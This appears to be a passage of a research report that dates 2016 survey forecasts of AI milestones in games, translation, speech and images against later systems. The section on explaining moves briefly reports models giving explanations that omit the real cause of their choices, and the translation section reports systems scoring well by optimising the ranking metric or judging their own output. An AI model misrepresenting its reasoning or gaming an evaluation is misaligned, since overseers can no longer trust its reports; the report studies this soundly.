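| Unfamiliar game | Match a novice after less than ten minutes of play | 12.4 years (late 2028) | No date | No date | None yet |
| Explaining moves | Give reasons that feel concise and complete to a layman, for any game a machine plays well | 10.2 years (August 2026) | No date | November 2022, ChatGPT | General-purpose model |

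### Poker

The World Series of Poker is a series of tournaments, and a commenter on Grace's 2020 post about Atari took the milestone to mean its Main Event, which is played as no-limit Texas hold'em. In this game, each player has two hidden cards, everyone shares up to five face-up cards, and players may bet any number of their chips.

The two candidates are poker programs by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. Libratus beat four human specialists in the two-player game in January 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both first compute a base strategy by playing against themselves, without using any human games.

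At each decision point, the program keeps a running total of its regret for every available action a. This is how much better it would have done, over T rounds of self-play, by always choosing a at that point instead of following its strategy at the time:

R(a) = Σₜ [vₜ(a) − vₜ(strategy)]

In the next round it ignores actions with negative regret and chooses among the rest in proportion to their total regret. If folding has a regret of −2, calling 3 and raising 1, it calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. In a two-player game, the average of all these strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. There is no such guarantee with six players, but the method still worked well.

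Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to compute. Libratus solved a simplified version, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only certain bet sizes, and then searched for better moves during play. Searching is harder in poker than in chess because a good bet depends on which cards the opponent thinks the bettor could have. If a player bets only on strong hands, opponents soon learn that a bet means a strong hand. Libratus therefore computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, covering every pair of cards it might hold, and made sure that the opponent could not profit by steering play into that part of the game. Overnight, it filled gaps in the base strategy that the professionals' bets had exposed.

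Pluribus searched only a few moves ahead. Beyond that point, the search allowed each player to follow either the base strategy or one of three versions of it, which favoured folding, calling or raising. The program therefore needed little computing power to run. Computing its base strategy took eight days on one 64-core server.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) reports that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands, a margin far too large to be luck. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. According to their *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, with a standard error of 2.5. That is a good win rate for a professional, but its 95% confidence interval just reaches zero.

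Pluribus was not trained for tournament play. In these matches, it began every hand with 100 big blinds, so a bad hand had no effect on the next one. In the Main Event, losses carry over, the compulsory bets keep rising, and players often have to play with only ten or twenty big blinds left. The prizes also make a player's last chips worth more than the same number of extra chips, which rewards caution at certain stages.

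"Well enough to win" must refer to a level of skill rather than a likely win. The Main Event had 8,569 entrants in 2019, so even a player with ten times the average chance would win it about once in 860 attempts. Pluribus had shown that level of skill in the hardest part of the task, no-limit play against several experts at once. Adding the tournament rules would probably have taken a well-funded lab much less than a year.

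No program appears to have shown this skill in public under tournament conditions, so the milestone has no date under the strict reading. Under the lenient reading, Pluribus met it on 11 July 2019, when Brown and Sandholm published their results, about half a year before the forecast median. Libratus, which played one opponent at a time, is a weaker candidate because a Main Event player faces a single opponent only at the end. Both are specialist systems. The regret method applies to many games with hidden information, but Brown and Sandholm grouped hands and bets specifically for poker, and neither program could do anything except play poker.

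### Angry Birds

Respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities gave this milestone a 90% chance of being feasible within six years, by mid-2022, according to the table in Levermore's post. The survey tied the milestone to the AIBirds competition, in which programs play levels they have not seen before. Grace noticed that the competition's website cited the survey as a reason to do better, so the forecast may have slightly affected the effort to fulfil it.

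The competition also has a contest between people and programs. TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* reports that Rudolph had the best human score in 2017 and that humans remained undefeated. *Hi-Phy* (2021), which presents a test of physical reasoning, reports that no approach had outperformed humans and that the human-machine challenge held after every competition had confirmed this. Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023), in *AI Birds*, write that programs had not come close to human performance or even beaten average players.

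Wolter and Haase work at the University of Bamberg, whose program BamBirds has won the competition three times. It plays as follows:

1. It finds the objects in a screenshot and describes how they relate, for instance that one block of ice supports another.
2. Hand-written rules suggest shots, such as knocking out a support so that a stone falls on a pig.
3. It gives each shot a confidence rating, which it lowers if a later bird would suit the target better.
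4. After the shot, it compares the bird's path with its prediction and corrects its estimates of the slingshot's position and the scale of the picture.
5. When a level is over, it predicts which level would now gain it the most points and plays that one.

BamBirds failed to solve 32 of 131 competition levels in a test that allowed five minutes for each. One difficulty is planning. In one level, a blue bird comes before a yellow one, and only the yellow bird can break through both wooden pillars to reach the pig. If the blue bird hits a pillar, stones fall and make the level impossible, so the right first move is to waste the blue bird. BamBirds can't predict this, so it has to fail, restart the level and try something else.

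Simulating the physics does not solve the problem either. IHSEV, a program that relied on simulation, outscored BamBirds in the 2016 quarter-final and semi-final, where the levels were simpler, but lost to it in the final, 288,720 points to 451,250. Small errors in estimating the blocks' positions or weights grow quickly when a tower collapses.

Deep Q-learning, the method behind the Atari results, has done worse in the Angry Birds competition. DQ-Birds, the best learning-based entry, learned from about 115,000 game situations and solved three of eight levels in the 2017 quarter-final. Learning programs are at a particular disadvantage because they have no access to the game's physics and the interface runs in real time, so they can't play millions of games overnight.

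A lab could avoid much of this by writing its own imitation of the game and training on that. It is uncertain whether any leading lab has tried, but Wolter and colleagues mention no such entry, and BamBirds itself comes largely from student projects and theses. They doubt that a program will come close to humans soon. They blame the common design in which each module passes a single answer to the next, so that a later module cannot correct an earlier one. That may be right about programs like BamBirds, but it is weaker evidence about what a company could do with a thousand times the computing power.

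General-purpose models have also played Angry Birds. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models screenshots of 34 levels and asked for the angle and power of each shot. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 41% of the levels, compared with 65% for a human player and 18% for random shots. The models had no training on the task, and newer ones may do better. But the levels came from the original game, so some models may have read solutions to them, and the milestone requires beating the best human players on new levels.

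No program has therefore met the milestone under either reading, more than seven years after the median date.

### Learning from few games

The Go and 20-minute Atari milestones limit how much a system can practice. According to the survey's figures, AlphaGo had played 2,000 times as many games as Lee Sedol when it beat him in 2016. Computing time was cheap enough for researchers to run that many games, so they had little need for a program that learned as quickly as a person.

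Learning from few games is hard because each game gives little feedback. A game of Go has around 200 moves and only one result, so a program that starts from nothing needs many results to work out which moves helped. At 50,000 games, it would see about ten million positions. On Atari, the program must also learn what is on the screen, whereas a person already knows that ladders are for climbing and that falling is usually bad. To test how much this knowledge helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues redrew a simple game so that players could no longer recognise its objects and rules. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), they reported that the time people needed to finish it rose from two minutes to over 20.

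Go programs have become more efficient, but not enough to meet the limit. The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which AlphaZero later played, needed 4.9 million games. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that includes some knowledge specific to Go, became stronger than the best human players in a 2019 run of about 4.2 million games, which is still more than 80 times the limit. Starting from human games would not meet the limit either, because the original AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 of them before it began playing itself.

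The milestone's wording limits how many games a program trains on but not how long it may analyse each one. A program that knows the rules could therefore learn more from its 50,000 games by spending days analysing every position, much as a professional studies variations without playing them. A well-funded lab might make considerable progress this way, though none seems to have published such a result.

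The forecast for Go depends heavily on how the survey asked the question. Levermore used only the answers that gave dates for fixed probabilities, and their median was 8.5 years, or the end of 2024. The combined median is more than twice as long. A scorer using the shorter figure would call the forecast too early, while one using the combined figure would wait until about 2034 before judging it.

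For Atari, the strongest evidence is from a benchmark that allows 400,000 frames of play on each of 26 games, or about two hours. Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), presented EfficientZero, the first program whose median score on this benchmark was above the human baseline. It is a version of MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead. EfficientZero's main changes make that model learn faster:

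- The model predicts what the next screen will look like in its own internal representation, then checks the prediction against the real screen. This gives it something to learn from on every frame, even when the score doesn't change.
- It predicts the total reward over the next several moves, because the exact frame on which a point arrives is hard to guess.
- It recalculates the value of old moves with its current model, since they came from a weaker player.

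EfficientZero's median score on 26 games was above the human baseline, so it beat the human score on at least half of them. Later programs, including BBF (2023) and EfficientZero V2 (2024), scored higher with the same amount of play.

Two hours is six times the milestone's 20-minute limit. The milestone only requires beating a human novice, though, while the benchmark's baseline comes mostly from the professional tester whose scores Agent57 had to beat, so a program that stopped after 20 minutes might already outscore a true novice on many games. But this milestone is about practice time, so a sixfold overrun is too much even for the lenient reading. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also marks both the Go and the 20-minute Atari milestones as unmet in its own table of verdicts.

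If two hours of play is accepted, EfficientZero met the Atari milestone in 2021. It would count as a general method, since it learns each game from scratch with the same algorithm.

### An unfamiliar game in ten minutes

The milestone on unfamiliar games also limits practice, to less than ten minutes, but it allows the system to train on other games first. That favours broadly trained models, which can apply knowledge from elsewhere, as people do. The milestone is difficult because a random computer game could be a card game, a flight simulator or a fast shooter, and the question includes difficult games.

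Several agents built on general models now play commercial games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), which uses the company's Gemini model, follows instructions in 3D games, including some it did not train on. But carrying out an instruction such as "chop down that tree" is easier than playing a game as well as a novice. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the games researchers have used, such as *Civilization VI* and *Red Dead Redemption 2*, rely on scripted stories or discrete rules, so an agent can do well with rules of thumb.

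In the researchers' own tests, from August 2025, the models did worse than people at games of physics and timing. In *Cut the Rope*, a player has to cut ropes at the right moment to swing a piece of candy to a monster. The best model, Claude 4.0 Opus, completed 26% of the levels, compared with 41% for people, even though the researchers had simplified the controls to help the models. A common mistake was to cut a rope before the candy had enough momentum.

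Newer models have made large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unfamiliar. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every model, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

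ARC-AGI-3 tests the most important part of the milestone, learning an unknown game by playing it, but its games are less varied. They are turn-based puzzles on a small grid of coloured squares, with no time pressure and few possible actions, and the foundation wrote them all for one benchmark. A model that solves them could still be very bad at a racing game. The test also compares the number of actions a model and a person need, whereas the milestone limits playing time, so neither percentage directly shows whether a model can play at novice level after ten minutes.

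GPT-6 Astra with the second harness still counts as a general-purpose model if the harness's features help just as much with other long tasks. The large difference between the two scores shows that how a model's memory is set up can matter as much as its ability to work out rules.

No system meets the milestone under the strict reading. Under the lenient reading, ARC-AGI-3 covers too narrow a range of games to count as a close enough equivalent. A more generous scorer could reasonably date the milestone to September 2026, two years before the forecast median.

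### Explaining a machine's moves

As worded, the last milestone requires explanations that feel "concise and complete to a layman" for any computer game that a machine can play well. The explanations can come from a different machine than the one that plays the game.

Levermore changed his verdict to "met" after playing Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its own moves well. He also asked it to imagine watching Agent57 play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* for ten seconds, and it clearly described what the agent was doing and why. But ChatGPT had not seen the agent play, so its account was a plausible story about the game that would have been equally convincing if Agent57 had done something else for different reasons.

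Language models can also give misleading reasons for their own choices. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A model commenting on a separate chess engine has even less information, because it receives the engine's moves and perhaps its evaluations, but not how the engine arrived at them.

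In one game from the physics tests by Xu and colleagues, Claude 4.0 Sonnet had to move a robot arm to a green object. It gave sensible descriptions of how the arm would swing and unfold, but it sent the same six commands on the fifth attempt as on the first, and had changed only one by the twelfth. In a pool game, GPT-4o-mini cleared every table by hitting the ball as hard as possible along the most direct line. Someone who saw only the perfect score might have thought the model used a much cleverer strategy.

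A true explanation may also be too long or too strange for a layman. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that do not appear in human chess and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions, after which the grandmasters were better at finding AlphaZero's moves. If some of AlphaZero's ideas were new even to grandmasters, an explanation of a few sentences for a beginner would have to leave a lot out.

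The disagreement over this milestone is therefore about what "explain" means. Under the strict reading, an explanation has to give the machine's actual reasons, for any game, and nobody appears to have demonstrated this. Under the lenient reading, which takes the phrase about how the explanation feels literally, ChatGPT has met the milestone since its release on 30 November 2022. However, Levermore's evidence is his own impression of two games, and no panel of laymen judged the answers. ChatGPT counts as a general-purpose model because OpenAI did not make a separate version of it for explaining games.

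### General-purpose models at chess, Go and poker

General-purpose language models have been much weaker at playing games than at discussing them. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, held a chess knockout between eight of these models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final, and some earlier games ended because a model could not produce a legal move. Winning the tournament was not evidence of specialist-level strength, since Stockfish, a specialist chess engine that has been stronger than any human for years, would have beaten all eight easily. The models in that tournament are now more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed.

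Poker has shown a similar gap, which adaptation can reduce. In *PokerBench* (2025), Zhuang and colleagues tested language models on 11,000 poker situations with known near-optimal answers. All the models performed poorly at first but improved markedly after further training on poker. The improved versions count as adapted general models. In Go, the well-known victories over top professionals are still those of specialist systems and general methods, such as AlphaGo and its successors.

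A general-purpose model that can run software can play well more easily by installing Stockfish or KataGo and copying the engine's moves. The combination would be an adapted general model, even if the model found and installed the engine without help.

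## Translation, speech and images

In translation contests, general-purpose models have competed against systems built only to translate, and have won. There are fewer direct comparisons in speech and images, where specialist systems were the first to meet every milestone that has a date. The medians in the table come from Grace and colleagues, except the one for grouping images, which comes from Levermore and is based only on the fixed-probabilities answers.

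| Milestone | Main condition | 2016 median | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Match a fluent but untrained bilingual on most types of text and most popular languages | 8 years (mid-2024) | November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General-purpose model |
| New language | Match a team of experts, using one bilingual document | 16.6 years (early 2033) | No date | No date | None yet |
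| Speech from films | Translate speech in a language known only from subtitled films | 10 years (mid-2026) | No date | No date | None yet |
| Transcription | Match a typical person on varied accents in a noisy place | 7.8 years (early 2024) | No date | September 2022, Whisper | Specialist system |
| Reading aloud | Sound like a voice actor to an expert listener | 9 years (mid-2025) | No date | May 2022, NaturalSpeech | Specialist system |
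| Phone banking | Match human operators without annoying customers more | 8.2 years (August 2024) | No date | No date | None yet |
| Grouping images | Sort pictures of unseen kinds of object into classes | 4.5 years (end of 2020) | Mid-2021, NCL | Mid-2021, NCL | Specialist system |
| One picture | Recognise an object in real scenes after one labelled image | 9.4 years (late 2025) | No date | No date | None yet |
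| New camera angle | Turn a short video into a realistic one from a very different angle | 11.6 years (early 2028) | No date | March 2020, neural radiance fields | Specialist system |

### Translation at the level of an untrained bilingual

Microsoft made the first well-known claim of human-level translation in March 2018. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues) describes a system that combined several networks trained only to translate. Bilingual raters scored its output from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time. The difference between its scores and those of professional translators was not statistically significant, which was how the team defined parity.

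Two groups soon found problems with the test. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that about half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and such translations tend to be simpler than ordinary Chinese. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations did better than the machine's. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators whether the machine's or the human's translation was more accurate. With isolated sentences, they chose the machine's 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. With whole articles, they chose the human's 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. Readers of a whole article can notice when the spelling of a name changes or a pronoun refers to the wrong person.

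Parity by Microsoft's definition is also easier to reach when the ratings are noisy, because noise hides real differences. Translation ratings are very noisy. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reports that ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points.

These criticisms matter less for the milestone than for Microsoft's claim, because the milestone compares the machine with an untrained bilingual. Microsoft's system may well have been better than such a person at translating Chinese news, but it covered only one language pair, one direction and one type of text, so it did not meet the milestone. CUBBITT, an English-to-Czech system, did not meet it for the same reason. Popel, Tomkova and colleagues reported in *Transforming machine translation* (2020) that CUBBITT preserved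 the meaning of news stories better than a professional agency did, even when raters saw the context. The raters found the agency's text more fluent.

In July 2022 Meta released NLLB-200 (short for "No Language Left Behind"), a single network that translates between 200 languages, many of which earlier systems had handled badly or not at all. Its average score on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, was 44% higher than the previous best. A higher BLEU score is not evidence of human-level quality, and Meta did not show that the model matched bilingual people across most of its languages. NLLB-200 is a specialist system because it only translates.

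#### The annual contests

The best human comparisons come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly contest on newly collected texts. Its 2023 findings were subtitled "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet", and general-purpose language models took the lead a year later.

In the 2024 and 2025 contests, annotators mostly used Error Span Annotation, marking the faulty stretches of a translation and then giving it an overall score. The organisers put systems that the scores can't reliably separate into the same cluster. They also enter professional human translations, which can rank above, level with or below the systems. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) report the results.

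| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language pairs with human evaluation | 11 | 16 |
| Best system overall | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which won 9 pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 14 pairs |
| Professional translation in the winning cluster | 7 of 11 pairs | 6 of 15 pairs |
| Hardest type of text | Speech | Speech |

The professionals' decline is more striking because the organisers had made the 2025 texts harder. For news, speech and social media, they used a model to estimate from the source text alone how badly systems would translate each document, and kept the most difficult ones. They also limited the English news to opinion pieces, which have a more complex style than ordinary reports. At least one machine still ranked above the professional translation in nine of the 15 language pairs.

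Some of those professional translations may have been poor. In 2024, an automatic check gave the Hindi ones a low score. The company that supplied them insisted they were flawless, but human annotators later put them in the third cluster. Beating one agency's translations is therefore weaker evidence than beating professionals in general, but it is still good evidence that a system can match an amateur.

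Systems built only for translation fell behind large language models. Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the language models on every task, according to *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* by Dranch (2025), one of the contest's organisers. Most teams in the 2024 and 2025 contests had also switched to language models, which they usually trained further on translation. One of these adapted general models, Unbabel's Tower70B, won eight language pairs in 2024 and came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

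Both rounds showed that a comparison of this kind needs human judges. In 2024, Unbabel's Tower70B came first in every language pair on the automatic ranking, but not on the human one. Unbabel had chosen among candidate translations using an automatic metric that was also used in the organisers' ranking. In 2025, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one pair on the automatic ranking, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

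For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every entry by comparing systems directly. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the organisers would focus their own tests of language models on those with open weights. The contest may therefore provide less evidence about closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which won the two earlier rounds.

Automatic scores published by Tencent for texts from the 2026 contest suggest that a small translation model can now nearly match the largest general-purpose ones. The main measure in *Hy-MT3* is the average score from two language-model judges. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5, Tencent's largest translation model 85.6, and Microsoft Translator 66.5. With a different judge, the first two were almost level at 81.7 and 81.1, and Microsoft Translator scored 67.0. A DeepSeek model had the highest score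 on the main measure, 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges, so it may have benefited from scoring its own translations. Tencent's result in the 2025 contest is another reason to wait for human rankings before concluding that the gap has closed.

#### Dating the milestone

The 2024 contest covered news, fiction, social media and speech, a reasonable sample of "most types of text", but it left out contracts, medical leaflets and technical manuals. Its languages included Czech, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Hindi and Spanish, but not Arabic, which the milestone names. Under the lenient reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the milestone when WMT published these results in November 2024, a few months after the median date.

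The 2025 contest added Egyptian Arabic, Korean and Italian, along with languages that few systems support, such as Bhojpuri and Maasai. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results there in November 2025 are enough to satisfy the strict reading. Some doubt remains because nearly all the human-evaluated pairs had English or Czech as the source language, and none had English as the target. Language models are trained on more English than any other language and usually find it easier to translate into, so this gap probably doesn't change the conclusion. Weaknesses remained with slang, misspellings, specialised terms and grammatical gender, but an untrained bilingual would have trouble with some of these too.

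Both models are general-purpose, since neither Anthropic nor Google made a separate version for the contest. But no contest has included untrained bilinguals, the people whom the milestone describes. If someone had compared the work of a few hundred of them with Google Translate's in 2021, a specialist system might have met the milestone first. Levermore judged the milestone unmet in February 2023. The record shows which kind of system first did well enough against professionals, a later and harder test than the one the survey set.

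### A language known from one document

The milestone on newly discovered languages requires a system to learn a language from one text that also exists in a known language, as scholars did with the Rosetta Stone. Language models usually can't be tested fairly on this because their training data includes text from the internet, where even rare languages have some presence.

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues avoided this problem by using Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no written presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), they gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They did not train the models further but put the material in the prompt, either as passages that a search program picked for each sentence or as long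 excerpts from the book.

They scored the results with chrF, which compares sequences of characters in a translation with those in a reference. If P is the share of the translation's sequences that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the translation, then

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

so missing material costs more than extra material. One of the researchers also learned Kalamang from the same book and took the test.

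| Direction | Best language model | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

A few months later, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window large enough for the whole book. Google reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner, but was still clearly worse at translating from Kalamang into English.

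In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the grammar book's translated examples from its explanations and found that almost all of the book's benefit came from the examples. They also trained a conventional translation model on those examples, and it did about as well as a language model given the book. For this task, then, a general-purpose model had no clear advantage over a specialist one trained on the same sentences.

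The Kalamang test is easier than the milestone in two ways and harder in one. A linguist had already worked out the grammar and explained it in English, while the milestone allows only a single bilingual document. The human standard was also one motivated learner, while the milestone requires the level of a team of experts. The test is harder because the grammar book isn't guaranteed to contain every word of the new text, as the milestone assumes the bilingual document does. Even the lenient reading gives no date for when the milestone was met, and the median forecast is still more than six years away.

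A related milestone is to translate speech in a new language "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new ...". This could mean films in which the actors speak the new language and the subtitles repeat their words. A system would then learn how the language sounds and looks in writing, but would have to infer the meaning from the pictures. It could also mean English films with subtitles in the new language, which would give the system translations but no recordings of the language. Meta's SeamlessM4T (2023) translates speech from about 100 languages, but it learned from recordings and text matched across languages, which the milestone allows only for languages other than the new one. Nobody seems to have published a test under this restriction, perhaps because a developer who wants to support a language will use whatever data exists.

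### Transcribing speech

The usual measure of transcription is the word error rate,

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words actually spoken

In October 2016, four months after the survey closed, Microsoft claimed to have matched humans at transcribing recorded telephone conversations. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system got 5.8% of words wrong in calls between strangers and 11.0% in calls between friends and relatives. Professional transcribers got 5.9% and 11.3% wrong.

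IBM then measured human performance again with more careful transcribers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the human error rates fell to 5.1% and 6.8%, still better than the 5.5% and 10.3% of IBM's system. The paper also reports that 36 of the 40 speakers in the first set of calls appear in the standard training data, so a system may already have learned those voices. By August 2017 Microsoft had reached 5.1% on the first set. None of these results would satisfy the milestone, which requires a variety of accents and a noisy environment.

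OpenAI's Whisper, released on 21 September 2022, is a much better candidate. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with matching transcripts. Such audio includes speakers from around the world, background music and recordings made with cheap microphones. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* reports tests of Whisper on datasets it was not trained on. Compared with a model that was equally accurate on clean audiobook recordings, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across the other datasets. Several rival systems beat it in quiet conditions but fell behind when loud pub noise was added. On a set of 25 recordings, its error rate was within about a percentage point of those of professional transcription services.

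In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) made the more relevant comparison, with ordinary listeners. They played British listeners and several systems the same sentences, some masked by noise. The large version of Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise. That exception matters because other people's talk is the most common noise people have to follow a conversation through.

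Whisper also sometimes invents text, which people rarely do when transcribing. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said. When Kocmi and colleagues transcribed YouTube clips for the 2025 WMT contest, they had to go back to an older version of Whisper for some English and Czech clips because the newer one had invented text or left out the punctuation. They think transcription errors are the likely reason speech was the hardest material to translate.

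Under the lenient reading, Whisper met the transcription milestone when it was released. The strict reading has no date because pub noise is still a gap and no test varies both accents and noise while comparing systems with typical people. Systems from 2026 might well pass such a test.

Whisper is a specialist system, like NLLB-200, though its class is debatable. The same weights transcribe nearly 100 languages, translate speech into English, identify the language and detect whether anyone is talking. Earlier developers often made a separate version for each accent or dataset, but OpenAI didn't. However, all of Whisper's tasks take in speech, and nearly all of the output is the words that someone said, so they are related tasks under the four classes. A scorer who gives more weight to the variety of conditions than of tasks could call Whisper general, but that label would then also fit most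 modern translation systems.

### Reading aloud

In December 2017 Google presented Tacotron 2, which turns text into a spectrogram (a picture of how loud each pitch is over time) and then into sound. Listeners rated its sentences 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness and a professional's recordings 4.58. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues) also reports a side-by-side comparison, which can reveal differences that separate ratings hide. Listeners preferred the human recordings by a small but statistically significant margin.

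Microsoft closed this gap in May 2022. In *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues asked listeners to compare synthetic sentences with recordings of the same sentences on a scale from −3 to +3. The average score was −0.01, with no significant difference between the two.

This result satisfies the lenient reading but falls short of the full milestone. The recordings came from a volunteer reader of public-domain books, while a voice actor would have used more varied intonation. The listeners were not audio experts, and they heard only single sentences. A passage is harder to read well because the right emphasis often depends on what came before, and flat delivery that sounds fine for five seconds can become noticeable after a minute. Nine months later, Levermore applied the full wording and judged the milestone unmet.

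Voice cloning has since made such systems more flexible. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues reported that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be real, compared with 62% of real ones. The study again used short clips and ordinary listeners. No published test seems to have asked experts to distinguish a long passage read by a machine from one read by an actor, so the milestone has no date under the strict reading.

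NaturalSpeech is a specialist system. Microsoft trained it on one woman's voice, and it could do nothing except read text in that voice.

### Phone banking

The telephone banking milestone requires more than good speech recognition because it includes one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card or finding something on the bank's website. The evidence should therefore cover how many problems the system solved and how callers felt about it, and should preferably come from someone who isn't selling a product.

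Companies have mostly published their own figures. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its text-chat assistant, built on OpenAI's models, was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and matched human staff on customer satisfaction. No outsider checked the figures. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again.

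Commonwealth Bank in Australia provides a more direct test, because it used a voice system for banking calls. In July 2025 the bank cut 45 jobs, saying the system had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had not adequately assessed whether it needed the roles. Both sides had an interest in their accounts, but the bank's admission weakened its earlier claim. The case is weak evidence about the technology, since a bank can install a poor system when a better one exists, or misjudge its staffing.

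No bank or regulator appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns similar callers to a machine or a person and records whether the problem was solved, so the milestone has no date under either reading. The general-purpose models of 2026 could plausibly do much of this work. A bank would still need to connect one to its accounts and identity checks, and the result would probably be an adapted general model.

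### Images

The survey's first image milestone requires a system to sort pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object into the right groups after training on other kinds. Researchers call this novel class discovery. The usual test uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The system gets labels for 882 classes and must group unlabelled pictures from 30 others. Its accuracy is the share of pictures in the right group, after researchers match its groups to the true classes in the way that gives the highest score.

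Accuracy on this test rose quickly, from about 74% in 2018 to 82.5% in 2020. In mid-2021, *Neighborhood Contrastive Learning for Novel Class Discovery*, by Zhong, Fini and colleagues, reported about 91% with a method called NCL. This method trains the network to give similar internal descriptions to pictures whose descriptions are already close, and different descriptions to the rest. The word "correctly" in the milestone sets no threshold, but 91% seems enough even for the strict reading. A scorer could object that the researchers told the program how many groups to find, which the wording neither allows nor forbids. The trained network only sorted images, so it is a specialist system.

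A general-purpose model may group the pictures perfectly and still have trouble meeting this milestone, because its developer can't easily show that the classes were new to it. If the model was trained on much of the web, its training data probably included nearly every kind of object that a test could use, often with its name.

The same problem affects the milestone on recognising an object from one picture, which uses the platypus as its example. On the most common benchmark, a program is given one labelled picture from each of five classes and must sort new pictures into those classes. Hu, Li and colleagues reached about 95% in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (2022), compared with 20% for guessing, using a network already trained on a large set of other images. Most of the benchmark's pictures show one object in plain view, but the milestone requires recognition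 in real scenes, where the animal may be half underwater or one of several in the frame, "to the extent that a typical human can". A fair test would use photographs of newly invented objects in cluttered places and give people the same task. Without such a comparison, the milestone has no date under either reading, although current models might pass.

#### Filming a scene from a new angle

The third image milestone requires a system to watch a short video of a scene and build a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle. Neural radiance fields, or NeRF, made this look achievable in March 2020. In *NeRF*, Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a small network to represent a single scene. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour and a density, which is high where there is something solid.

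To draw one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene and samples points along it. With δᵢ as the distance from one point to the next, the colour of the pixel is

C = Σᵢ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ, where Tᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ₌₁ⁱ⁻¹ σⱼδⱼ)

Tᵢ is the fraction of light that gets past everything in front of point i, so a wall hides whatever is behind it. Training compares these colours with real photographs and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. Once the network fits the photographs, the program can draw the scene from new camera positions, including reflections that change as the camera moves. The original version needed a day or two of training for each scene.

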